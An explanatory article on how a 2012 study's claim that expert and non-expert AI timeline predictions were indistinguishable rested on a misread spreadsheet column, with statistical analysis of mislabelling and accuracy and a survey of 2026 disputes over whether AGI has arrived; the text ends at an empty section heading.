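# Why expert and non-expert AI timeline predictions looked statistically alike

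## The 2012 finding and the predictions behind it

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have predicted when human-level artificial intelligence will arrive, and philosophers and journalists have made such predictions too. People who plan around these dates want to know whether the experts' predictions deserve more weight. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) compared 95 published predictions and reported that those of experts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that this finding rested on an error, and Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. They had thought a spreadsheet column recorded whether each predictor was an expert, when it actually recorded how the predictor had argued.

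Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit formerly called the Singularity Institute. They had reasons to expect poor predictions before they looked at any data. The psychologist James Shanteau had listed ten features of a task that help experts become good at it, such as repetition, problems that break into parts, and feedback on whether a judgement was right. Armstrong and Sotala thought that AI prediction clearly had only one of them, which was that people expect and allow some errors. Feedback was especially lacking, since someone who predicts AI in thirty years may wait thirty years to learn whether they were right. The database was meant to show whether actual predictions were as poor as this reasoning suggested.

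### How 257 statements became 95 dates

The Singularity Institute commissioned and paid for the data collection. Armstrong released the data on 22 August 2012 in a post titled *AI timeline prediction data*, crediting Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter with gathering it and Sotala with analysing and categorising it. Wang and Potter had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 statements about the future of AI. The collection was broad because Armstrong and Sotala counted as a prediction anything that narrows what one should expect of the future, including an argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies.

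Armstrong found that 95 of the 257 could be read as giving a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's. The comparison used only these timeline predictions. Their dates often required interpretation. In *AI timeline predictions* (2012), the blog post that first announced the results, Armstrong warned that very few predictors had named a year and given it a 50% chance. Some gave ranges, others were talking about child-like or superintelligent machines, and a few entries summarised surveys of many people.

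Even predictors who used similar words could have different events in mind. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), a page from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, gives two examples from interviews with AI researchers. Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean that a machine would process information on roughly the same principles as people do, whatever its behaviour. Nils Nilsson reframed the question as when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. Those two events could happen decades apart, and a spreadsheet with only a date column doesn't record which one a predictor meant.

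Armstrong then reduced each entry on the list to a single year. When a predictor gave a range, he took its mid-point, rounded down, so AI "within about 100 years" could become AI in 50 years. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which documents a later, edited version of the data, gives this example and objects that people who write "within about 100 years" and people who write "in about 100 years" probably don't mean dates half a century apart. Where a predictor named a year with a 50% likelihood, Armstrong used that year. For a survey he used the median expert's answer, so a poll of dozens of researchers carried the same weight as one journalist's guess. When a predictor gave a date only for AI below or above human level, he kept that date uncorrected, reasoning that the list held about as many of one kind as of the other.

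He was open about how much judgement this involved, and called some of the choices "somewhat arbitrary". He also put two versions of the spreadsheet online, one with his dates and one without, and urged readers to decide on their criteria before producing their own dates. The public spreadsheet later allowed Grace to find the mistake.

Armstrong computed a lead time for each prediction, the number of years from when it was made to its predicted date for human-level AI. For example, he predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207, a lead time of 200 years. He classed himself as a non-expert and said he no longer stood by that date.

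### What "indistinguishable" meant

Armstrong and Sotala reported 62 expert predictions and 33 non-expert ones. They described the experts as people with expertise in relevant fields, such as AI research and computer software development, and the non-experts as journalists, writers and amateurs. Under this generous definition, a software developer with no research record would have qualified as an expert, though a reader who hears that "AI experts" did no better than the public will probably picture AI researchers. Elsewhere in the same paper, they grouped physicists and mathematicians with people whose views on AI deserve no special trust, so the line between experts and non-experts was debatable even as they described it.

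The abstract compresses the result into one word, "indistinguishable", and that word has since done duty for three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that experts and non-experts have the same distribution of lead times, which is what the paper's graphs show. Armstrong and Sotala drew a histogram of lead times for each group, called the two "almost identical", and pointed to a cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead in both. They took this as a hint that both groups arrive at their estimates by similar psychological routes. In the August blog post, Armstrong had noted that the amateurs showed no small rise at 50 years and were relatively more likely to put AI more than 75 years away, but he considered these differences minor. People who give the same lead time can still disagree about when AI will arrive. Someone who wrote "in twenty years" in 1965 expected it forty years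 earlier than someone who wrote the same thing in 2005.

A separate claim is that experts agree with one another no more closely than non-experts do. The expert dates were far apart, although one would hope that people drawing on shared knowledge would reach similar ones. Armstrong and Sotala observed that gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common, and took this as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well. That observation covered only experts, and figures for both groups did not appear until the journal article, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. It gives a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 26 years for expert predictions and 27 for non-expert ones.

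Those two numbers are very close, but they exclude every prediction beyond 2100. The 2012 paper had seven such predictions, three of them from experts. If the 2014 calculation dropped the same seven, it removed about 5% of the expert entries and 12% of the non-expert ones. Armstrong had also noticed the groups diverging among very long predictions, though with so few cases the difference may be chance. Still, cutting both groups off at 2100 will tend to make their spreads look more alike than they were, so the match shouldn't carry much weight.

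The 2012 paper is ambiguous about whether experts are more accurate than non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that they could see no difference between expert and non-expert "performance", and concluded that nothing in the data indicated that experts "brought any added value". But beside the histograms they conceded that the resemblance "does not preclude the possibility of experts being more accurate". This caveat is correct, because two groups can have the same spread of lead times while one is closer to the truth, and in 2012 nobody could check predictions for dates still in the future. Three months after the paper appeared, Armstrong wrote a short post on Sotala's behalf, *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (2013), which summarised the earlier work without this caveat, as having suggested little difference between the groups "in terms of predictive accuracy".

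Armstrong and Sotala also examined 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI. The lead times in these failed predictions looked like those in the other two graphs, and Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent predictors were repeating old mistakes. This adds some reason to doubt everyone's dates, but it gives no way to rank experts against non-experts.

All of these judgements about likeness were made by eye, and the paper gives no significance test, which would estimate how often chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed. A commenter on the August post was more than 95% confident that a formal analysis would find no difference between the groups. Armstrong agreed, and explained that he had not done one because, with so little data and so many possible biases, it "would only give us a spurious feeling of certainty". A p-value computed from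 hand-assigned dates would indeed look more exact than it was, but data too thin to support a test are also too thin to establish his published conclusion that the two groups were alike. When AI Impacts edited the dataset, it did not check whether the finding survived its changes, partly because whether there is "a visible difference" is a matter of judgement, and its judgement might have differed from the authors' even without the changes.

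### From blog post to correction

Armstrong published the first account on 17 August 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI, and the data five days later. The paper followed in the proceedings of *Beyond AI*, a conference in Pilsen, and a LessWrong post of 18 November, *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012), announced it. One of the first commenters liked the paper but thought its criticism of expert predictions "pretty weak". He wanted a more rigorous assessment, and wondered whether non-experts were taking their cue from experts, in which case similar predictions would not reflect badly on the experts. Another commenter remembered seeing many non-experts do this. The reply was that predictors rarely cited one another and that many of the dates seemed to be individual guesses. They argued sensibly about how to interpret the similarity, and all assumed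 that the spreadsheet had classified experts and non-experts correctly.

The claim meanwhile appeared in more formal publications. Armstrong and colleagues submitted the journal article in March 2013, and it was accepted in April and published online a year later. Most of it concerns five famous predictions, starting with the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, but in a section on timelines they repeat the earlier result and state that there is "no evidence that expert predictions differ from those of non-experts". In 2015 Springer reprinted the conference paper in an edited volume, as Armstrong and Sotala (2015), *How we're predicting AI*, with the claim unchanged in the abstract.

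The AI Impacts page on the accuracy of AI predictions, marked as updated on 4 June 2015, lists the similarity of expert and lay opinion among the reasons for distrusting timelines, but includes a warning that the finding "is in doubt at the time of writing, due to errors in the analysis". Grace, who had worked through the data for AI Impacts, published the full explanation on 17 May 2016. She had delayed it, hoping to redo the comparison with people properly classified, but decided it was better to stop others relying on the result.

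Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction that June. He blamed the mistake on a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what his coding of the data meant, and added that nobody would have caught it had they kept the data private. He objected when some readers concluded that the case against expert timelines had collapsed altogether, arguing that experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had still failed, and the psychological work on expertise still gave grounds for pessimism. He is right that these points don't depend on the faulty column, but they don't compare experts with non-experts either.

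The mislabelling does not affect the paper's other well-known result, the cluster at 15 to 25 years, because Armstrong found it in the predictions as a whole before he divided them into groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still cites the 2015 reprint for that pattern but cautions that it comes from a limited dataset.

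## How the expert label came to record something else

Armstrong and Sotala said their ultimate aim was to find out which methods of predicting AI work and which people predict it well. Before turning to dates, they sorted the methods they found in published predictions into six kinds, and they used the same scheme to code their database. The scheme takes up eight columns in the public spreadsheet, one for each method, one for restatements and one for entries whose method was unclear.

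| Label | How the predictor reached the date |
|---|---|
| Outside view | By gathering similar cases and arguing that AI will follow the same pattern |
| Non-causal model | By extending a trend without knowing what drives it, such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip |
| Causal model | By working out a result from known causes, as a physicist does |
| Philosophical argument | By reasoning about what minds and machines are, sometimes to the conclusion that AI is impossible |
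| Expert authority | By expert judgement, without further argument |
| Non-expert authority | By the judgement of people with no special knowledge of AI, such as journalists, or historians speaking outside their field |
| Restatement | Presumably by repeating an earlier prediction (the paper gives no definition) |
| Unclear | By no method that the coder could identify |

A single prediction can draw on several of these methods. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the "Law of Time and Chaos", proposed by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil takes an outside view when he groups computing with biological evolution and with technology in general. He then builds a causal model that uses Moore's law as an input, and offers his own expertise as the main evidence that his law is accurate. Anyone coding such a prediction has to decide which method it mainly relies on, and the answer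 may depend on the passage. Kurzweil might explain his hardware trends at length in a book and only state a date in an interview, without having changed his mind.

The paper describes expert authority as reliance on the status of the predictor, whose experience may give them insights that their arguments can't fully capture. From the comments in the spreadsheet and their context, Grace concluded that the label was used both when an expert consulted their own intuition without further justification and when a non-expert based a date on what experts thought. The label would therefore apply to a reporter who repeated a professor's hunch, but not to a professor who defended a date with a graph of computer speeds.

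### How the column was misread

Armstrong and Sotala wrote that they had also marked each prediction as "expert" or "non-expert". Grace found no such column in their spreadsheet, and this was her main clue that something had gone wrong. In the spreadsheet, 62 of the 95 entries carry the "expert authority" label and 33 do not, and the paper reports exactly 62 experts and 33 non-experts. If Armstrong and Sotala had kept a separate expert column in a private copy of the data, it would have had to produce the same split by coincidence. Sotala, who had categorised the data, also thought that someone must have mistaken the "expert authority" label for the expert label.

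This account is a reconstruction, which Grace qualified with "as far as I can tell". Nobody involved described the moment of the mix-up. Sotala wrote only that he had coded the data "in one way" and that a failure of communication followed, without saying whether he or Armstrong had misread the column. The paper doesn't name anyone who judged the predictors' expertise. Most likely, Sotala filled in the method columns, and Armstrong, who had worked out the dates and needed to split them into two groups, took "expert authority" to mean that the predictor was an expert. The mistake would have been easy to make because each method had its own column, so this one divided the whole list into marked and unmarked entries, just as a real expert column would have.

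They also had little reason to look again, because they had expected this result. If the experts' dates had been wildly different, one of them would probably have gone back to check who was in which group.

A reader commented on Grace's post to ask how she had caught the error, hoping to learn how to catch others like it. She replied that she didn't remember well, but her best guess was that she had wanted to see how the comparison would come out after AI Impacts had removed some of the entries. She would have needed the expert column for that, and she couldn't find one. Catching the error required trying to repeat the comparison, because the paper describes the expert coding in plain terms and a close reading would not have revealed the problem.

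### Who ended up in each group

Five people have at least one entry with the "expert authority" label and at least one without it: the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the statistician I. J. Good, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Kurzweil. Grace remarked that similar predictions from experts and non-experts are less surprising "when they are literally the same people". She added that these repeated entries make up only a little over 10% of the data, so they can't explain the whole resemblance.

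She also named five people who seemed to her to be in the wrong group, if an expert is someone who works or has worked in artificial intelligence. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics researcher, were labeled non-experts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach were labeled experts. Darrach had written in 1970 that AI was close, and he presumably got the label because he was reporting what researchers had told him.

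If so, Sotala coded Darrach's entry correctly, and may have coded all the others correctly too. The error arose only when the labels were used for a purpose he had not designed them for. This makes it hard to spot in the spreadsheet unless one asks whether Hutter is a non-expert.

Labeling Darrach an expert and Hutter a non-expert is wrong under any reasonable definition, but the total number of mislabeled entries depends partly on what "expert" means. The 2012 paper also counted people with expertise in software development as experts, and Kurzweil would meet that definition more easily than Grace's. Bostrom had written about when computers would match the brain's processing power, which only some people would accept as relevant expertise.

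### How much of a difference the error could hide

Mislabelling makes two groups look more alike than they are, because each group's average includes some people who belong in the other. Suppose that true experts give an average lead time of E years and true non-experts an average of N years. If a share p1 of the people labelled "expert" are true experts, that group will average p1 × E + (1 − p1) × N. If a share p0 of the people labelled "non-expert" are in fact experts too, that group will average p0 × E + (1 − p0) × N. Subtracting the second average from the first gives:

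observed gap = (p1 − p0) × (E − N)

With perfect labels, p1 is 1 and p0 is 0, so the observed gap equals the true gap. If the labels are unrelated to expertise, the two shares are equal and the observed gap is zero, however far apart the true groups are.

If five of the 62 "experts" are really non-experts and five of the 33 "non-experts" are really experts, the share of real experts is 57/62 in the first group (p1) and 5/33 in the second (p0). The difference is about 0.77, so a true gap of ten years would appear as 7.7 years. With fifteen errors in each group, the difference falls to 47/62 − 15/33, or about 0.30, and the ten-year gap would appear as three years. Each additional pair of errors, one in each group, removes another 4.6% of the true gap. Removing the gap entirely would take 21 or 22 errors in each group, which is nearly half the list.

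Grace counted only about ten obviously dubious entries. Her named examples add up to ten if the five people who appear in both groups are all experts, each with one entry wrongly labelled non-expert. In that case, eight of the 33 "non-expert" entries came from experts and two of the 62 "expert" entries came from non-experts, so the measured gap between the groups would be 60/62 − 8/33, or about 0.73, of the true gap. Each error shrinks the gap more if it is in the smaller group, but even if all ten were there, the measured gap would be about 0.70 of the true one. On her count, then, the mislabelling alone would not have hidden a large difference between experts and non-experts.

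In Armstrong and Sotala's data, 21 of the 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%) fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. The formula also works for percentages, so a factor of 0.73 would turn this observed difference of 5.5 percentage points into a true one of about 7.6. With fifteen errors in each group, the true difference would be about 18 points. The first correction would hardly have changed anyone's impression of the graphs, but the second might have. With so few predictions, chance could easily account for the observed difference, so the corrected figures only show how much the number of errors matters.

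The formula assumes that the people in the wrong group are typical of the group they belong to. This may well be false here, because experts were misplaced among the "non-experts" when they gave reasons, and the experts who give reasons might have unusual views. In an invented example, the 60 correctly placed experts average 30 years, all true non-experts average 40, and the eight misplaced experts average 10. The true gap between experts and non-experts is then a little over 12 years. But the misplaced experts pull the "non-expert" average down to about 33 years, and the observed gap is only 2.4 years, so the ten errors hide four-fifths of the difference.

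The misplaced experts may have leaned optimistic, since Goertzel, Hutter and Schmidhuber all work on AGI, and AGI researchers were the most optimistic group in a table that Armstrong made for Grace's post to replace the faulty comparison. They needn't have been as extreme as those in the invented example, and if they had been unusually pessimistic, the error could have made the groups look further apart than they were. Still, a few errors can distort a comparison substantially.

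Grace thought that expertise and "expert authority" were "fairly related", but not closely enough for the finding to be much of a sign about experts. Ten of the 95 entries stood out to her as mislabelled. If those were the only errors, the label should still carry a good deal of information, but she had not checked the data carefully or assessed each person's expertise, so the true number could be higher. She also considered another 30 entries dubious for other reasons. Those entries may be in the right group, but if they are unreliable, they weaken any comparison that includes them.

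Her caution seems right, though the mislabelling alone is a weaker reason for it than readers of the correction might assume. If roughly ten people were misplaced and they were fairly typical, the graphs would still have shown a difference of several decades between experts and non-experts, but could have hidden a difference of a few years. To learn more, someone would have to classify the people on the list, which Grace thought looked straightforward.

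### What the comparison tested instead

Armstrong and Sotala had actually compared predictions that rested on expert judgement alone with all the others. This is fairly close to testing whether people who give reasons for a date choose different dates from people who don't. Grace noticed that Armstrong and Sotala had therefore unintentionally found that predictions based on expert authority look much like the rest.

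Armstrong and Sotala advise readers to look for experts who present their findings as a model, citing research in which simple models outperformed the experts whose criteria they were built on. They complain that surprisingly many predictors neither build a model nor break the problem into parts. If building a model usually led people to a different date, one would expect expert and non-expert predictions to look different.

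Grace doubted that the similarity meant much. She thought it was probably fairly random whether someone mentions their reasons on a given occasion, and several people in the data relied on expert authority about half the time. Kurzweil gives much the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends. On this view, the label mostly reflects how much a person happened to explain in the passage the researchers found. A less charitable explanation is that people settle on a date first and find an argument for it afterwards. The spreadsheet can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because it records what people published and not how they arrived at their dates.

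The two groups also do not cleanly separate predictions with arguments from those without. The 33 entries without the label include any that rest on non-expert authority, as well as the restatements and the unclear cases, none of which has to contain an argument. The 62 entries with the label include non-experts who relied on experts, and those experts may have had detailed reasons that the non-experts left out. Grace described one group as most of the non-experts plus experts who gave reasons, and the other as experts who gave no reasons plus "non-experts who listen to experts". She called this division "pretty random" and thought it hard to draw useful conclusions from it.

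The eight columns would allow a better test, comparing predictions based on the four kinds of argument (outside view, causal model, non-causal model and philosophical argument) with those based on the two kinds of authority, and leaving out the restatements and unclear cases. The argued group would contain at most 33 predictions, probably fewer, and several would come from people who also appear in the other group.

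### The claim after the correction

In 2026, ten years after Grace's post, the American research organisation RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which quotes the original finding in a chapter on the limits of forecasting methods. The chapter doesn't mention the correction.

RAND states that large language models did the primary drafting of the report and that human researchers directed the work, checked its facts and revised it. An ordinary fact-check could also have missed the problem with this sentence, because the quotation is accurate and the claim does appear in the reprint that RAND cites. A checker would have needed to know that a separate blog post had withdrawn the claim. The chapter's main point, that nobody can score predictions of AGI until AGI arrives, doesn't depend on the sentence, but a reader would still come away believing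 that someone had compared experts with non-experts and found no difference.

People who look up the paper itself can also easily miss the correction. A copy of the conference version on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, includes the claim in its abstract, results and conclusion, with no notice of the error. The Future Skills Centre, a Canadian training and employment organisation, also lists Armstrong and Sotala's paper in its online library with the claim unchanged.

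Sotala, a coauthor of the 2012 conference paper, notes in *Academic Papers*, the list of publications on his website, that one of the paper's conclusions is flawed. He refers readers to Grace's post and thanks her for catching the mistake. He also lists the 2014 journal article by Armstrong and colleagues, which repeats the claim, without a warning.

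## What the comparison measured, and why it was not accuracy

Even if the spreadsheet had labeled all 62 "experts" and 33 "non-experts" correctly, the graphs would have compared only how far in the future each group placed human-level AI. Most readers want to know which group comes closer to the true date, but nobody could have graphed that in 2012 because the date was still unknown.

### What the histograms count

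A histogram of lead times shows how many predictions fall into each band of years. Armstrong and Sotala gave exact counts for only one band, 16 to 25 years, which contained 21 "expert" and 13 "non-expert" predictions. For the other 41 "expert" and 20 "non-expert" predictions, the phrase "almost identical" is based on how the bars looked.

The paper left out the differences that Armstrong had seen at 50 years and beyond 75. In *AI timeline predictions* he counted twelve predictions beyond 75 years without giving the split between the groups, and the seven dates after 2100 are too few to show whether the groups really differed there. Still, a difference at the long end would matter most to anyone making plans, because changing a prediction from 20 years to "not this century" would alter those plans more than changing it from 20 years to 25.

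Armstrong pointed out that doubters in the early decades of computing tended to call AI impossible, and that claim has no date to plot on the graphs. A group whose members all say "twenty years" will therefore produce a graph of the same shape as a group in which half say "twenty years" and half say "never". If experts and non-experts differed in how often they ruled AI out, comparing lead times could not have revealed it.

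Similar lead times might be evidence of how people choose dates. Armstrong and Sotala tested one candidate explanation, the so-called Maes-Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. It fit the data badly, as only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later found practically no correlation between age and lead time in its edited dataset (−0.017, where 0 means none). The other candidate was that people pick a date close enough to make their work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass them during their careers. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with people sincerely believing that AI was about twenty years off.

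### Same lead times, different dates

A predicted date is the year of the prediction plus the lead time. A histogram of lead times leaves out the year of the prediction, and an invented example shows how much information this omission can lose.

| Group | Year of prediction | Lead time | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1960 | 60 years | 2020 |
| A | 2000 | 20 years | 2020 |
| B | 1960 | 20 years | 1980 |
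| B | 2000 | 60 years | 2060 |

Each group has one lead time of 20 years and one of 60, so their histograms are identical. But both predictions in group A are for the same year, while those in group B are 80 years apart.

The general rule uses variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and covariance, which is positive when later predictors give longer lead times and negative when they give shorter ones:

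variance of dates = variance of years + variance of lead times + 2 × covariance of years and lead times

In both groups, the years in which the predictions were made have a variance of 400, and so do the lead times. The covariance between the two is −400 in group A and +400 in group B. The predicted dates therefore have a variance of 400 + 400 − 800 = 0 in group A and 400 + 400 + 800 = 1,600 in group B, a standard deviation of 40 years. The histogram of lead times reflects only the second term in each sum, which is 400 for both groups.

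The real predictors did not closely resemble either group. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its lead time. If everyone had predicted the same date, as group A did, lead times would have shrunk by a year every year and the correlation would have been −1. A correlation near zero means that people kept placing AI about as far ahead as their predecessors had. But AI Impacts calculated it for all predictors together, and comparing experts with non-experts would require a separate correlation for each.

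Armstrong and Sotala also plotted predicted dates against the years the predictions were made, and saw no difference between the groups there either. One commenter on the August post added diagonal lines to Armstrong's scatter plot to mark which points referred to the same calendar year. The commenter thought that a wave of non-experts had predicted fairly early dates during the dot-com boom, and that a wave of experts had followed with somewhat later ones. Another commenter warned that clusters found in so few points often fail to reappear in new data. The expert labels were also faulty. If the pattern were real, though, a histogram of lead times could conceal it.

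Agreement within a group has to be measured separately. The standard deviations that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2014 leave out every date after 2100. The interquartile range, which is the number of years covered by the middle half of a group's dates, would make that cutoff unnecessary. If nine people give dates from 2020 to 2060 at five-year intervals, the standard deviation is about 13 years and the interquartile range is 20. If the last person changes 2060 to 2207, the year Armstrong once predicted, the standard deviation rises to about 54 while the interquartile range stays at 20.

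A fair comparison would use predicted dates rather than lead times, include only predictions from roughly the same years, and count each person once. Counting each of Kurzweil's predictions separately would treat their similarity as agreement among experts.

### Why nobody could score accuracy in 2012

Scoring a prediction means comparing its date with the date of the event. In 2012, only the 15 failed predictions had passed their dates, and the other 80 named later ones. Any correct prediction had to name a date after 2012, so it could not yet have counted as a success.

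One could calculate a minimum error for the failed predictions. By 2012, someone who had predicted AI for 2000 was at least twelve years too early, and perhaps fifty. Comparing the groups' failure rates wouldn't have helped much, as groups A and B illustrate. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030. By 2026 both of group A's predictions have failed and only one of group B's has, yet group A is off by ten years on average and group B by forty. Group A's average error can't exceed group B's, whatever year AI arrives. Failure rates favour people who name distant dates, because a prediction such as Armstrong's 2207 can't count as failed until its date has passed.

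A single date is also hard to score, because Armstrong was looking for the year by which each person thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Someone who gave 2010 as that year also thought there was a 50% chance that AI would come later or never, so its absence in 2011 does not show that they judged badly. Later studies have checked forecasters against many resolved questions, to see whether events rated at 50% happened about half the time. That check isn't possible here because the 95 predictions all concern one event. Even after AI arrives, whoever came nearest may just have been lucky.

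The scatter of the dates does reveal something about accuracy, since dates fifty years apart can't all be close to the truth. For any group,

average squared error = (standard deviation)² + (average predicted date − true date)²

The second term can't be negative, so the root of the average squared error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) is at least as large as the standard deviation. With the 2014 figures, it is at least 26 years for the "experts" and 27 for the "non-experts", whenever AI arrives. This is a decent reason to distrust both groups, but it doesn't show which is more accurate, because the second term depends on the true date. If two groups each had a standard deviation of 26 years but averaged 2030 and 2060, and AI arrived in 2030, their typical errors would be 26 and about 40 years. If AI arrived in 2060, the first group's error would be about 40 years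 and the second's would be 26.

### The comparison with failed predictions

Armstrong and Sotala thought the graph of the 15 failed predictions had an "uncanny similarity" to the graphs of "expert" and "non-expert" predictions. Some similarity was inevitable, because those two graphs together covered all 95 predictions (62 "expert" and 33 "non-expert"), including the 15 that failed.

The failures were also a selected sample. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so its lead time could be at most 42 years if it was made in 1970 and 17 years if it was made in 1995. Armstrong addressed this in *AI timeline predictions*, where he argued that the failed group lacked very long predictions because nobody before the 1990s had given a lead time above fifty years. That works for the 1950s, since even a fifty-year prediction from 1955 had come due by 2012, but not for 1980,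 when a forty-year prediction would have pointed to 2020 and so would not have been in the failed group. He also said that early sceptics seldom gave long dates because they were calling AI impossible instead.

A better test groups all predictions, failed or not, by when people made them. AI Impacts did this by splitting its edited dataset at the year 2000 and comparing the share of each group that expected AI within ten years, within twenty, and so on. The shares never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, a gap that chance would fairly often produce. However, people made most of the predictions within twenty years of one another, so the similarity is not very surprising.

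All six predictions from before 1980 had lead times below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time (one half multiplied by itself six times). If AI Impacts noticed the pattern before calculating the odds, that figure slightly overstates the result. A prediction made before 1980 with a lead time under 30 years gives a date before 2010, so all six had failed by the time Armstrong and Sotala wrote. At least some of the failed predictions were therefore more optimistic than later ones, although AI Impacts read the statements differently from Armstrong and Sotala and its list is not quite the same as theirs.

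Armstrong thought it "extraordinarily unlikely" that well-informed modern experts would arrive at the same distribution of lead times as their mistaken predecessors. A weaker version of this argument still holds. If knowledge of AI had improved greatly, one would expect some sign of it in the lead times. He also acknowledged that AI might really be close this time. Someone who predicts AI "in twenty years" every year from 1960 onwards will eventually be right once, but the lead time alone won't show which year.

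### Whether anyone can score the predictions in 2026

The median date in the original dataset is 2030, so by December 2026 fewer than half of the 95 predictions have come due. The share is higher for older predictions. In its edited dataset, AI Impacts puts the median date at 2024 for predictions from before 2000 and at 2042 for those made since. Among the examples in the 2012 paper, the dates have passed for Alan Turing's expectation of a 30% pass rate in 2000 on his test of human-like conversation, and for Hall's 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade. Kurzweil's date for a computer passing the Turing test, 2029, is still ahead.

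In 2012 everyone could agree that human-level AI had not arrived, but people now disagree about whether it has. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) objected that neither man had specified a definition or a test. It listed tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's and found that none is generally accepted.

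OpenAI emphasised Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, declined to call Astra AGI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the magazine he would "eat my hat" if Astra couldn't be beaten by an eight-year-old at something trivial. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge the claim by. For instance, she asked which humans OpenAI meant by its phrase "generally smarter than humans", and smarter at what.

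Researchers are divided too. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 52.4% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, the answers suggest persistent disagreement about both what AGI means and how far along it is. The sample is too small to give precise shares for the whole field, but the 23 people who said AGI already existed are far from a consensus in either direction.

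Newer models haven't settled what counts as human-level AI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes the blog One Useful Thing, defined it narrowly as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Even by that definition, he judged Anthropic's latest model only "almost" there. In November, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude, Elon Musk said superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines still couldn't learn to drive in twenty hours, as a 17-year-old does, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Unless the definition is fixed first, "human-level AI" can refer either to the hardest thing AI has reportedly done, as Musk used it, or to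 the easy things it still can't do, which LeCun emphasized.

The choice of definition can move the date by decades. A December 2024 AI Impacts survey asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported the answer as 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. Part of that 56-year gap may come from the wording, and the researchers who ran the survey couldn't fully explain it. But someone who predicted AI for 2040 and someone who predicted it for 2100 could each claim to be the better forecaster, depending on which event counts as AI.

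If Brockman and Huang are right, one could now calculate an error for all 95 predictions. Kurzweil's 2029 would be about three years late and Armstrong's 2207 would be 181 years late. One would still have to compare experts with non-experts who spoke at about the same time, since the date was easier to judge in 2010 than in 1960. If Walsh and LeCun are right, the list still contains only failed and open predictions, as it did in 2012, though more have now failed. Both sides can agree that the dates before 2026 were too early, but not on how to score the rest, which make up more than half of the list.

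## Whether samples of 62 and 33 could have shown a difference

Two samples can look alike because the groups they come from are alike, or because the samples are too small to show a difference. Armstrong and Sotala published no estimate of how large a difference could have gone undetected with their 62 "expert" and 33 "non-expert" predictions, so the figures below are new calculations from those counts, using standard textbook formulas. Sotala later acknowledged that the labels did not record expertise, but samples of this size would have had the same limits with correct labels.

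### How often a test finds a real difference

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 20 times to test whether it is fair. A fair coin gives 15 or more of either side only about 4% of the time, so a result that lopsided would be decent evidence of bias. But the biased coin produces such a result only about one time in eight, so the test usually misses the bias. With 200 tosses, the equivalent threshold is 115 of either side, and the biased coin reaches it almost four times in five.

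Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. In the coin example, power is 13% with 20 tosses and 79% with 200. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, and they try to collect enough data for 80% power. A nonsignificant result from a test with 13% power is very weak evidence that the coin is fair.

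### What the two groups could have revealed

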